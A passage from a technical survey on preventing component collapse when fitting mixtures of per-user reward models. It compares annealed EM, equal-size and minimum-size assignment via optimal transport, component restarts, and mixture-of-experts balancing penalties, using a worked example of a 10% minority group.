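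Annealing also ends as ordinary soft EM, so unlike a constant leak, it leaves a correct model unchanged. But it is slow, because every round retrains the reward models and a contested difference takes about 46 rounds to grow tenfold at $\beta = 0.9$, compared with 15 at $\beta = 1$. The components also have equal weights when they separate, and with only two contested labels per user, the expected answers do not then move the weights towards the true 9:1 split.

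*Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients* addresses the speed problem by letting $\beta$ go above 1. In the running example, this would make the contested difference grow faster, but the accidental differences would grow too.

Researchers have also combined annealing with hard assignment. *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning* (Perera, Letzelter and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that output several guesses, because training only the closest guess can end in an arbitrarily poor local minimum. *Compote* (2026) applies an equivalent loss to recommender systems to stop several predictions of a user's next choice from collapsing into one.

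## Balanced reassignment and restarting empty components

A leaky update trains an empty component on everyone's labels, so the component learns the pooled answers. Balanced reassignment instead gives the component its own users by requiring the assignment in every round to satisfy a rule about component sizes, such as equal sizes or a minimum number of users. A developer can also wait until a component empties and then refill it, split a large component in two, or restart training. All of these methods keep components in use, but the users in a component may still have different preferences, as they often do in the running example.

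### Equal sizes as a transport problem

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, dealt with collapse in image clustering. They trained a network without human labels by alternating between assigning each image to a cluster and training the network to predict the assignments. With no further rule, the network can predict perfectly by putting every image in the same cluster. They therefore required all clusters to have the same size, a constraint that *A note on constrained k-means algorithms* (2000) had already added to k-means. (K-means is the standard clustering algorithm. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.)

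For users, let $Q_{ik}$ be the fraction of user $i$ assigned to component $k$. The equal-size assignment solves

$$\max_{Q \ge 0} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_{ik} \log L_{ik} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k} Q_{ik} = 1, \quad \sum_{i} Q_{ik} = \frac{N}{K}.$$

This is an optimal transport problem, like shipping goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Each user supplies one unit, each component receives $N/K$ units, and the cost of assigning user $i$ to component $k$ is $-\log L_{ik}$. $Q$ may contain fractions, but if $N/K$ is a whole number, at least one optimal solution assigns each user to a single component.

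With two components, balanced reassignment ranks users by their log-likelihood under component 2 minus their log-likelihood under component 1, and assigns the half with the largest differences to component 2. An advantage for component 1 that is the same for every user does not change the ranking, so neither the mixing weights nor an early better fit to the common comparisons can leave component 2 empty.

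The ranking can still pick the wrong users. Suppose again that component 1 has learned the pooled answers and component 2 gives every answer a probability of one half. An unusual answer on a common comparison moves a user up the ranking by 2.2 nats, while a B on a contested one moves them up by 1.0. Component 2 then receives 13.4 majority users and 1.6 minority users, almost the same as the 13.5 and 1.5 in a random half. After the refit, component 2 gives the usual answer on common comparisons a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.96 in component 1, and both components prefer A on contested ones. The next round produces the same assignment, so training stops. The components have equal sizes, but they separate users by how many unusual answers they happened to give.

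### The Sinkhorn iteration

General solvers for transport problems are slow with millions of images and thousands of clusters. Asano and colleagues therefore solve an approximate version, which adds a penalty of strength $1/\lambda$ on assignments that differ from an even division of every image. Its solution has the form $Q_{ik} = u_i v_k L_{ik}^{\lambda}$, and the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds the factors $u_i$ and $v_k$ by rescaling a table with one row per user and one column per component:

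1. Fill the table with the likelihoods, each raised to the power $\lambda$.
2. Multiply each column by the number that makes it sum to $N/K$.
3. Multiply each row by the number that makes it sum to one. This disturbs the columns, so return to step 2 until both sets of sums are right.

The algorithm works for any target sizes if those sizes replace $N/K$ in step 2. *Rethinking Semi-Supervised Node Classification with Self-Supervised Graph Clustering* (2025) uses the same alternating rescaling, with equal target sizes, to cluster graph nodes.

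A large $\lambda$ gives nearly hard assignments. At $\lambda = 1$, the assignment follows Bayes' rule, except that the mixing weights are replaced by factors $v_k$ chosen to make the average responsibilities equal. Suppose the components in the running example have the correct reward functions. With equal weights, the minority component starts with 8.6 users. Successive rescalings raise this to 12.1, 13.7 and 14.5, approaching a limit of 15. At the limit, the assignment uses a weight of 0.83 for the minority component, although its true weight is 0.1. The refit then raises the component's probability of A from 0.20 to 0.54, so the constraint turns a correct fit into one where both components prefer A.

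In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) introduced SwAV, which applies the equal-size rule within each batch of images instead of across the whole dataset. Three iterations were enough to compute the assignments. They kept the assignments soft because rounding them to hard ones gave worse results in batches. They found that too strong a smoothing term, which corresponds to a small $\lambda$, divides every image evenly among all clusters. The clusters are then equal in size but all represent the same thing, which in a reward mixture would mean duplicate components.

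A batch with fewer images than clusters cannot be divided equally among them, so Caron and colleagues add about 3,000 stored images from earlier batches when batches are small. Small batches of users would need similar care, because a batch of ten of the running example's thirty users has no minority user 28% of the time, and the rule then assigns five majority users to the minority's component.

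### Minimum sizes

A weaker rule sets only a minimum size for each component. Bradley, Bennett and Demiriz (2000), in *Constrained K-Means Clustering*, found that k-means often left clusters empty. On 300-dimensional web-browsing data, it left an average of 4.1 out of 50 clusters empty, and 12.1 out of 100. They kept the k-means objective but required each cluster $k$ to hold at least $\tau_k$ points. When users are assigned to components, the same rule replaces the equality constraint on component sizes with $\sum_i Q_{ik} \ge \tau_k$.

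The assignment step is then a network flow problem. Each point sends one unit to a cluster, each cluster $k$ keeps its minimum of $\tau_k$ units, and the rest flows to an artificial node without adding to the objective. If the minimums are whole numbers, some optimal flow again assigns each point to a single cluster. According to Bradley and colleagues, algorithms designed for networks usually solve such problems 10 to 100 times faster than general linear-programming software.

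A constraint on cluster size sometimes improves the solution an algorithm reaches, even though it cannot improve the best possible solution. Bradley and colleagues ran k-means with and without minimum cluster sizes from the same starting points on two real datasets, and small minimums often gave lower total squared distances. On 351 ionosphere measurements with 5 clusters, this held up to the largest minimum they tried, 50 points. With 20 clusters, the average cluster has only 18 points, and a minimum of 10 gave worse results because it forced distant points together. *Size Matters* likewise argues that size constraints can help clustering avoid poor local optima with nearly empty clusters.

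Unlike an equal-size rule, a minimum size has no effect on the assignment once every component meets it. In the running example, a minimum of three users does not change the correct assignment, but a minimum of five forces two majority users into the minority's component.

### How many outsiders a small group can absorb

Suppose users have given enough labels to identify their groups. With equal sizes, each component must have 15 users, so 12 majority users join the three minority users. That component learns

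$$\frac{3 \times 0.2 + 12 \times 0.8}{15} = 0.68$$

as its probability of A. The other component contains only majority users and learns 0.8, so the minority no longer has a model that prefers B. With a minimum of five, two majority users join, and the probability is 0.44. The component still prefers B, but the reward gap shrinks from −1.39 to −0.24.

In general, let $n$ minority users pick A with probability $q < 1/2$, and let $m$ majority users, who pick it with probability $p > 1/2$, join their component. The component ranks B above A only if

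$$\frac{nq + mp}{n + m} < \frac12, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad m\left(p - \tfrac12\right) < n\left(\tfrac12 - q\right).$$

The number of outsiders a group can absorb depends on how strong each side's preferences are. In the running example, both margins are 0.3, so the outsiders must be fewer than the minority users. If the minority picked A with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, one outsider would cancel three minority users.

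When the margins are equal, a component must be less than twice the size of the group it is meant to represent. Under an equal-size rule with $K$ components, the group must therefore make up more than $1/(2K)$ of the population, which is 25% for two components and 10% for five. A 10% minority needs at least six components, most of which would be near-copies of the majority's model.

Each user has only two contested labels, so the assignment has to rely on them. The minority's component first takes users who answered B twice, then those who answered B once, then those who never answered B.

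| Required size of the minority's component | Learned probability of A, groups known | Learned probability of A, two contested labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The last column is lower because hard assignment makes a selection error when there are few contested labels. At a size of five, this error exactly offsets the error from the outsiders. With more contested labels, the results approach the middle column, so under an equal-size rule, more data makes the fit worse for the minority.

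This damage may not show up in a measure that averages over the population. With the groups known, equal sizes lose 3.8 nats compared with the correct fit, nearly as much as the 4.4 nats lost by a single pooled model, and a minimum of five loses 1.9. But the average reward gap on a contested comparison, with each user counted under their own component, is 1.07 with equal sizes and 1.11 in the correct fit. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) computes such an average from a mixture of user reward models fitted by hard-assignment EM. Equal sizes could be acceptable when only the average is needed, but not for training a separate language model for each component.

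Removing the constraint late in training can repair the fit. The majority's labels fit the component at 0.8 better than the one at 0.68, and the minority's labels fit the one at 0.68 better, so with enough labels the 12 outsiders leave and the refit recovers 0.8 and 0.2. But at first, each contested label from a majority user favours the right component by only 0.04 nats on average, and a single B outweighs almost three As. With two contested labels per user, everyone with at least one B ends up in the minority's component, which then has a 0.38 probability of A, the same as under ordinary hard assignment with equal weights.

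### Constraints that last and moves that don't

Under hard assignment with fixed weights, training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(w_{z_i} L_{i z_i}\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the component assigned to user $i$. If the same size constraint holds in every round, the previous assignment is always one of the permitted ones, so the best permitted assignment is at least as good. The refit does not lower the objective either. There are finitely many ways to assign the users, so training with exact refits must stop at some point. Bradley and colleagues prove this for k-means with minimum sizes. Asano and colleagues make a similar claim for their method, whose two steps share one objective. They contrast it with DeepCluster, an earlier method that alternates k-means with network training and has no common objective.

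The same argument works with a leak. PREC's bound depends on the assignment only through the sum above, so the best assignment under a size constraint also gives the best bound under that constraint. The proof by Kim and colleagues therefore extends to balanced reassignment if the mixing weights stay fixed and the same constraint applies in every round.

Occasional rebalancing has no such guarantee, because the previous assignment may not satisfy the balance rule when it is applied. If training has found the two true groups and a rebalancing step then moves 12 typical majority users to the minority's component, the log-likelihood falls by an expected 20.0 nats. Refitting recovers all but 3.8 nats of that loss. Ordinary assignment may then move the users back, and the next rebalancing moves them again, so training can cycle instead of converging. A developer can avoid this by saving the model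 before a forced move, training normally for a few rounds, and restoring the saved model if the objective has not improved.

A lasting constraint guarantees steady progress only among fits that satisfy it. With equal sizes, the correct 27-to-3 split isn't among them.

### Refilling an empty component

Bradley and colleagues mention two other ways to handle empty clusters, which are to restart from new centres or to reset the empty clusters and rerun the algorithm. A natural reset for a reward mixture gives the empty component the users whom the current model fits worst. Minority users should be among them, since the pooled model predicts the opposite of their contested answers.

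The running example has too few contested comparisons for this reset to work. Under the pooled model, one unusual answer on a common comparison lowers the likelihood as much as two Bs on contested ones. In a large population of this kind, nearly everyone in the worst-explained tenth has given at least four unusual answers on common comparisons. Minority users make up 11% of that tenth, compared with 10% of the population, so the reset is little better than a random draw.

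The component does not empty again after being refilled this way. With hard assignment and equal weights, it grows to include the 8 of the 30 users who gave three or more unusual answers on the common comparisons, and then stops changing. A developer who looked only at the component's size would conclude that the reset had worked.

Ranking users by their contested answers alone works much better. The worst-explained tenth then consists of users who answered B twice, and 64% of them belong to the minority. In practice, a developer has to guess which comparisons are contested, for example by picking those where the pooled probability is closest to one half. But the probability is also close to one half when every user finds the two responses equally good, and those answers provide no information about a user's group.

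### Splitting a large component

Another option is to replace the empty component with a slightly altered copy of a large one. The copy predicts the common answers about as well as the original, but the two components are nearly identical. As with any near-tie in the running example, soft EM widens their difference on the contested comparisons by only 17% per round. Training the copy briefly on users who answered B twice would make the two differ more from the start.

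When users give few informative labels, the likelihood is an unreliable test of whether a split was right. Separating the pooled component into the two true groups raises the expected mixture log-likelihood of all 30 users by only 0.4 nats. A second component with 20 reward gaps of its own can easily gain more than that by fitting noise in the labels, so a rule that accepts every increase in training likelihood will accept false splits.

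*Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (Newman, 2025) describes a sampler that adds and removes components without forced moves. Its prior requires every component to have at least one member but lets the number of components change. Each step picks a component at random, then removes a random member from it. That member joins an existing component or starts a new one, with probabilities that follow from the posterior. If it was the only member of its old component, that component disappears. Because the sampler picks the component first, it picks small components as often as large ones, so it removes unjustified components roughly $N/k$ times faster than a sampler that picks members directly, where $N$ is the total number of members and $k$ is the current number of components.

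An attempt to start a new component rarely succeeds when each user gives little evidence. If all 30 users are in one component and every number of components is equally likely in advance, Newman's formula puts a new component at a disadvantage of $\log 29 = 3.4$ nats. With a uniform prior on its answer probabilities, an empty component gives each answer a probability of one half, which adds 5.7 nats to the disadvantage for a typical minority user. The odds against starting a component are therefore about 9,000 to 1 per attempt. Newman's programs perform millions of steps per second, so these moves would still occur often. But the method needs a formula for the likelihood averaged over all parameter values, which exists for tables of yes-or-no answers but not for a neural reward model.

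### Starting points and repeated runs

Better starting points can make it unnecessary to rescue a component later. *The Sign Estimator* fits its mixture with a version of Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm. This version does not constrain component sizes, and whoever runs it chooses the starting rule. If the two components start from two randomly drawn users, as in Park and colleagues' practical variant, the users come from different groups 19% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one such start requires 15 runs, or about 150 if the minority is 1% of a large population.

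Spreading out the starting centres is meant to improve these odds. K-means++ draws the first centre at random, then each further centre with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre so far. For users who answer the same yes-or-no questions, the squared distance is the number of disagreements. In the running example, two majority users disagree on an average of 3.9 of the 20 comparisons, and a majority and a minority user on 4.6. Most disagreements arise by chance on common comparisons, so k-means++ raises the chance of drawing one user from each group from 19% to only about 20%. It should help more when the groups disagree about more of the questions.

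Even after a good start, training can end in a poor result, because a component trained on one user can overfit. Practitioners therefore usually run training several times and keep the run with the highest objective. This rule is sensible for the running example. Under hard assignment with equal weights, separating users by whether they ever answered B gives an expected log-likelihood about 9 nats higher than separating them by unusual common answers. Both fits are stable, so training that reaches the worse one stays there, but a fresh start can reach the better one. Restarts help less when there are many components, as Jin and colleagues' theorem implies.

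### Image clustering with uneven classes

Researchers have tested equal-size assignment mostly on images. Asano and colleagues tested whether the method depends on classes being equally large. They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. For light imbalance they removed half of one class, and for heavy imbalance they removed 10% of one class, 20% of the next, and so on. They trained networks with 128 clusters, then froze them and measured how well a simple classifier recognised the ten classes from the learned features.

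| Training images | Equal-size assignment | K-means assignment | Training with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 79.8% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| light imbalance | 79.5% | 77.0% | 90.4% |
| heavy imbalance | 77.2% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

Equal-size assignment outperformed k-means at every level of imbalance, and Asano and colleagues concluded that the method does not need equal classes. But they used 128 clusters for ten classes, so the constraint did little to force different classes together. Even if the smallest class kept only 500 images, it could fill two clusters of about 215. A reward mixture with two to five components lacks these extra clusters, so equal-size assignment could force different preferences into the same component.

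In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) show mathematically that several ways of learning image features, including SwAV, are variants of k-means and favour features that divide the images into groups of similar size. If a meaningful feature divides the images unevenly, training may discard it for a less meaningful one that divides them evenly.

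Their first experiment changed only which images appeared together in a batch. Each batch contained images from 960 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in the balanced condition, and from only two classes in the imbalanced condition, or eight for the method with the largest batches. In both conditions, every image was equally likely to appear over the whole of training. Imbalanced batches lowered ImageNet accuracy by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg, three methods with the bias towards equal groups. They lowered it by 0.1 points for MAE and 0.8 for data2vec, which lack that bias. The experiment did not include SwAV, so the evidence against its strict version of the constraint is theoretical.

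Assran and colleagues then replaced MSN's preference for equal cluster use with a preference for a chosen distribution. They tried the true class shares and a power law, in which the shares decline steadily from the largest cluster to the smallest. They trained on iNaturalist 2018, a set of plant and animal photographs with very uneven numbers per species, and on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size.

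| Training images | Preferred cluster shares | Accuracy on iNaturalist | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | equal | 29.1% | 59.4% |
| iNaturalist | power law | 30.1% | 60.1% |
| iNaturalist | true class shares | 32.1% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet | equal | 41.9% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | power law | 22.0% | 63.8% |

A mismatched target hurt results whether the classes were equal or uneven, but it did much more harm when the classes were equal and the target was uneven. On uneven data, an uneven target gained only one to three points, so replacing equal sizes with an arbitrary uneven target is not a safe default either.

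### Relaxing the size target

Later methods estimate the target sizes or let the data override them. *Long-Tailed Learning for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) sorts images into known and unknown classes of very different sizes. It estimates the sizes with a separate clustering step, then uses them as Sinkhorn targets. On an uneven version of CIFAR-100, the estimated targets raised overall accuracy by 5.8% compared with equal targets.

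The estimate can't come from a collapsed fit, because the fit's sizes of 30 and 0 would become the new target. Ordinary k-means isn't reliable either. Both *Long-Tailed Learning* and *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) report that it places most centres near large classes and few near small ones. In a reward mixture, the same behaviour would give the majority several components and the minority none.

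*SiamMM* (2025) questions the assumption of equal cluster sizes even for ImageNet. The categories there are similar in size, but more than a tenth of them are dog breeds, so the natural groups are uneven. SiamMM replaces k-means with a mixture model that learns how tightly each cluster's points are concentrated.

*SP$^2$OT* (2024) encourages equal cluster sizes but does not require them. Its assignment step adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the actual cluster shares and equal shares (this $\lambda$ is not the Sinkhorn exponent). It also assigns only part of the data at first, starting with the images whose cluster is clearest. In a reward mixture, this would postpone the assignment of users with one A and one B.

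For two components, the penalty gives a component with share $t$ of the users a bonus of

$$\lambda \log \frac{1-t}{t}$$

nats for each additional user. The bonus grows without limit as the component empties. At the minority's true share of 0.1, with $\lambda = 1$, it is 2.2 nats, which exactly cancels the disadvantage from mixing weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the components have the correct reward functions, each contested label of a typical majority user favours the majority's component by 0.83 nats. Three such labels are enough to outweigh the bonus, so with more labels per user, fewer majority users end up in the minority's component. A strict equal-size rule keeps moving users until the sizes match, however strong the evidence against it.

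All of these procedures can run on a reward mixture without changes to the reward models, because the assignment step needs only each user's likelihood under each component. We can't infer from the image results how well they would work there, because those results mostly measure feature quality, not whether a small group gets its own model. An image also carries far more information about its class than a user's few labels carry about their tastes. Neither Kim and colleagues nor the image-clustering studies tested balanced reassignment on reward models. A useful test would combine a known minority of 5–10% with few components and varying numbers of labels per user, and report the minority's reward error separately.

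## Penalties for uneven use, and the alternative of spare components

A balancing penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the components are used less equally. Engineers developed most of these penalties for mixture-of-experts language models, in which a small network decides which components process each piece of text. Some reward models use both the network and the penalty. An alternative is to fit more components than the population has groups, let training determine the weights, and delete the surplus components afterwards.

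### Weights that depend on the input

Researchers call the small network a gate, or router. It reads an input $u$, such as a prompt with a response or a stretch of robot movement, and outputs positive weights $g_1(u), \dots, g_K(u)$ that sum to one. A gated reward model then computes

$$r(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(u)\, r_k(u).$$

The average use of component $k$, written $\bar g_k$, is the mean of $g_k(u)$ over the training inputs. It replaces the mixing weight.

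Gated mixtures collapse much as mixtures over users do. Component $k$'s gradient is multiplied by $g_k(u)$, so a component that predicts slightly better early on gets more weight, trains more and improves further. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, call this a rich-get-richer dynamic. Language models usually run only the few components with the largest weights for each input, so the others get no gradient from that input, like an empty component under hard assignment.

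A neglected component also recovers slowly. Gates typically compute their weights with a softmax, which exponentiates each component's score and divides the result by the sum over all components. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show that when gradient descent adjusts these scores, a weight near zero barely moves even if raising it would lower the loss. With two components and a steady advantage for the neglected one, the recovery time is inversely proportional to the starting weight, so a component that starts at 0.001 takes about ten times as long as one that starts at 0.01. EM's mixing weights recover faster because each round multiplies them by a growth factor. At the 5% growth per round found earlier for a very small component in the running example, each tenfold increase takes 47 rounds.

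A gate that depends only on the input cannot distinguish between users. In the running example, majority and minority users compare the same two responses, so a gated reward model predicts the same probability for both groups. Its best prediction for a contested comparison is 0.74 for A, however many components it has. It is in effect one larger reward model, which can apply different criteria to different inputs but cannot represent two opinions about the same pair. MiCRo's gate does not depend on the user either, but MiCRo mixes the components' preference probabilities instead of their rewards, so its components can still represent opposite preferences.

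### PrefMoE

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a gated reward model on crowdsourced comparisons of robot movement. The model has four components, which share two encoders that process the robot's states and actions. The gate averages the encoders' outputs over time and computes a weight for each component. Each component has its own attention layers for relating states to actions, and outputs a reward for every moment. The model sums the weighted rewards over each movement and uses the totals in the Bradley-Terry formula.

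Yuan and colleagues add 0.01 times the following penalty to the preference loss, with the averages taken over a batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar g_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2.$$

They then trained robot policies on the learned rewards and compared PrefMoE with PrefMMT, which has the same architecture but only one component. On six locomotion tasks with labels from 100 annotators, they report average scores of 84.3 for PrefMoE and 77.4 for PrefMMT, although the six individual PrefMoE scores average 83.5. On two maze tasks the averages were 55.0 and 48.6, and on five manipulation tasks the success rates were 74.6% and 73.4%. They write that PrefMMT did slightly better on the medium maze, but the scores they report are 65.1 for PrefMoE and 60.4 for PrefMMT.

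Going from one component to two added 4.2 points on the locomotion tasks, and going to four added another 2.7. Each extra component adds parameters, so part of the gain could come from a larger network. A second test fits better with the claim that diverse annotators matter. With the same number of comparisons, PrefMoE's lead was negligible with labels from 10 annotators and substantial with 100. The gate's input doesn't include who gave each label, so this result does not show that the components correspond to groups of annotators. PrefMoE may instead cope better with contradictory labels. After Yuan and colleagues flipped a further 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its locomotion score, compared with 74% for PrefMMT.

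#### How strong the penalty is

At full collapse, one component has an average use of 1 and the other three have 0. The penalty is then $(3/4)^2 + 3 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.75$, which the coefficient reduces to 0.0075. An untrained reward model gives every answer a probability of one half, so its preference loss is $\log 2 = 0.69$ per comparison. The largest possible penalty is about 1% of that loss.

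A small penalty can still matter if the components fit almost equally well. Moving a small share of the inputs from component $j$ to component $k$ lowers the penalty at a rate of $2(\bar g_j - \bar g_k)$, which is at most 2. With a coefficient of 0.01, this acts like a bonus of up to 0.02 nats per comparison for the unused component. Early in training, this bonus could be enough to keep several components in use.

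It is far too little to help a component that has fallen behind recover. In the running example, the 5.7-nat gap between a trained and an untrained component is 0.29 nats for each of the 20 comparisons. The coefficient would have to be about 0.14 to cancel that gap.

The only evidence that the penalty prevents collapse in PrefMoE is a statement by Yuan and colleagues that, without it, the gate collapsed to a single dominant component within 1,000 epochs. They give no usage shares, no scores for the collapsed models and no results for other coefficients. Their project page, also titled *PrefMoE* (2026), repeats the claim without data. They trained for 10,000 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which could predate a collapse. The claim is plausible, but neither source shows how often collapse happened or how much it hurt performance.

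### The Switch penalty and the effective number of components

The most common penalty in language models comes from the Switch Transformer. It is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Switch}} = \alpha K \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\, \bar g_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the fraction of inputs that the gate sends to component $k$. The fractions $f_k$ come from counting, so they have no gradient, and training lowers the penalty by reducing $\bar g_k$ for the busiest components.

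Candocia and colleagues point out that if $f_k$ equals $\bar g_k$, the penalty without $\alpha$ is $K/n_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k \bar g_k^2}$$

is the effective number of components. It is $K$ when all components have equal use and 1 when a single component has everything. The PrefMoE penalty equals $1/n_{\text{eff}} - 1/K$, so it depends on the same quantity. Candocia and colleagues use a third penalty in their experiments, the KL divergence of the average use from equal shares. The next table compares the three for two components, without their coefficients.

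| Average use | Effective number | Switch penalty | PrefMoE penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The middle row is the correct fit for the running example. Its PrefMoE penalty is 64% of the penalty for a full collapse, so a term strong enough to prevent collapse also heavily penalizes the correct fit.

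Suppose a developer adds the PrefMoE penalty on the mixing weights to a mixture over users, with the rest of the loss averaged over users. If every user has given enough labels to identify their group, the penalty raises the minority's weight from 0.1 to 0.101 with a coefficient of 0.01, to 0.116 with 0.1, and to 0.278 with 1. Adding users does not reduce this distortion, because both terms are averages. The imaginary users in Dirichlet smoothing, by contrast, matter less as real users arrive. With only two contested labels per user, any positive coefficient leads to the same fit as Dirichlet smoothing, with equal weights and two components that prefer A.

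The penalty's effect also depends on the batch over which a system measures use. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), early language models applied the Switch penalty within small batches whose text often came from one domain. This spread every domain over all components and kept the components from specialising. Newer models measure use over a much larger batch. A reward mixture would have the same problem if a batch contained comparisons from only one user.

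### Rewarding confident assignments

A gate can satisfy any of these penalties by giving every component a weight of $1/K$ on every input. Average use is then equal, but the gate does not assign different inputs to different components. Yuan and colleagues suggest that PrefMoE's gate tends towards uniform weights on tasks where annotators agree.

Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Switching Linear Attention*, address this with a penalty based on mutual information. Their model is a language-model layer that fits a mixture of linear regressions as it reads a text, using a form of EM. The penalty is

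$$-\lambda_1 H(\bar g) + \lambda_2\, \overline{H(g)},$$

where $H(\bar g)$ is the entropy of the average use and $\overline{H(g)}$ is the average entropy of the weights for single inputs. The first term favours equal use over the whole text, and the second favours sending each input to one component. When the coefficients are equal, the penalty is proportional to minus the mutual information between inputs and components. This information is zero both for a collapsed gate and for one that always outputs $1/K$.

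The mutual information still depends on how large the groups are. If the assignments in the running example were certain, it would be 0.33 nats for a 9:1 split and 0.69 for an equal split. With the actual responsibilities, such as 0.64 for a user who answered B twice, the correct fit has only 0.13 nats. Maximising the mutual information would also push that 0.64 towards 1, which is more certainty than the labels justify.

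Lee and colleagues tested the penalty on models with 115 million parameters. The basic version collapsed severely without it. The penalty made almost no difference in another version, where the choice of component carries over from one word to the next. Carrying the choice over combines evidence from neighbouring words, much as a mixture over users combines all of a person's labels. This suggests that pooling related evidence can sometimes replace a penalty, but the study did not cover preferences.

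### Balancing without a loss term

Some language models balance their components without changing the loss. They add a bias $b_k$ to each component's score when selecting components, and update it after every training step:

$$b_k \leftarrow b_k + \eta\, \text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{K} - f_k\right).$$

The bias makes an underused component easier to select and an overused one harder. It affects only selection, and the original gate weights still determine how much each selected component contributes to the output. Hou and Yurtsever propose a version in which changes to the bias are proportional to the imbalance, so they become smaller as the loads approach equality.

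In control-theory terms, the Switch penalty responds only to the current imbalance. If the language-modelling loss keeps favouring a few components, some imbalance remains, and a larger penalty coefficient reduces but never removes it. A bias accumulates past imbalances, so an empty component's bias keeps growing until the component is selected again.

If the bias were applied to users under hard assignment, it would add nats in favour of a component. With steps of 0.1, the difference between two biases grows by 0.2 nats per round, so an untrained component would overcome its 5.7-nat disadvantage for a typical minority user in 29 rounds. But the updates continue until both components have 15 users. Hou and Yurtsever cite a proof that the bias is the dual variable of an assignment problem with a load constraint. The method is therefore a gradual form of the equal-size assignment in the previous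 section, and it distorts the minority's reward model in the same way.

### Equal load is a hardware goal

Large language models often place their components on different processors. The busiest processor delays the rest, so balancing the load saves time even if it does not improve the model. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, therefore treats useful specialisation as a separate goal, which even loads do not guarantee. A reward mixture with a few small heads on one language model does not have this bottleneck.

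*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) contains a proof that equal load and strong specialisation can coexist. The construction divides the inputs into equal parts and assigns each to a different component. An engineer can divide text in many ways, but 10% of users prefer B regardless of how the gate assigns inputs.

Experiments on language models show that balance and quality are only loosely related. Hou and Yurtsever trained models with 64 components per layer, first on books and then on computer code. Without balancing, 45% of the components ended with less than a quarter of an equal share. Yet perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.30, compared with 3.29 to 3.31 for the balanced models. The unbalanced result comes from a single run.

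They also continued training an existing model on code and measured how much it forgot. In the second column, a value of 1 is an equal share of the load.

| Balancing method | Load of the busiest component | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier data | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 0.50 |
| Switch penalty | 5.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 0.49 |
| bias, fixed steps | 2.01 | 2.19 | 7.36 | 0.46 |
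| bias, proportional steps | 1.90 | 2.19 | 7.39 | 0.46 |

All four methods learned the new data equally well, but the two best-balanced models forgot the most. Hou and Yurtsever think the biases sent code to components that had specialised in other subjects, overwriting what those components had learned. In the running example, equal-size assignment likewise overwrote what the minority's component had learned.

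Results elsewhere vary with the model and the method. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), balancing raised the score on a long-text retrieval test from 10.9 to between 12.8 and 15.5 at one of two model scales. At the other, the Switch penalty lowered the score from 28.5 to 23.6 or 21.3, depending on whether balancing applied within each layer or across all layers. The language-modelling loss changed by no more than 0.003 in any of these runs. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a change to the architecture raised the effective number of components per input from 1.88 to 3.25 without a significant change in accuracy. That paper computes the effective number from entropy, so its values are not directly comparable with those in the earlier table.

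Balancing methods do not always balance the load. *Robust Experts* (2025) found that the Switch penalty failed to prevent collapse in an image network with eight components, while an entropy-based penalty kept more of them active. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that bias-based balancing made the load much more uneven as the number of components grew. In Hou and Yurtsever's experiments, the load under the fixed-step version also became less even with more components, but it stayed more even than under the Switch penalty.

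### More components than groups

Candocia and colleagues take the opposite approach to a penalty. They fit more components than there are groups and leave the mixing weights free. In their model, each data point belongs to one of $m$ hidden groups. Its input $x$ comes from a round Gaussian cloud around that group's centre $\mu_\ell$, and its response is a linear function of the input plus noise, $y = x^\top\theta_\ell + \epsilon$. The fitted model has $n$ components, each with its own centre, linear function and mixing weight. Its predictions are those of a gated mixture with a softmax gate, in which the score of component $i$ is

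$$x^\top \mu_i + \log \pi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_i\rVert^2.$$

The mixing weight $\pi_i$ therefore acts as a learned bias in the gate. It is fitted through the likelihood, whereas the biases in the balancing rule are adjusted toward a target load.

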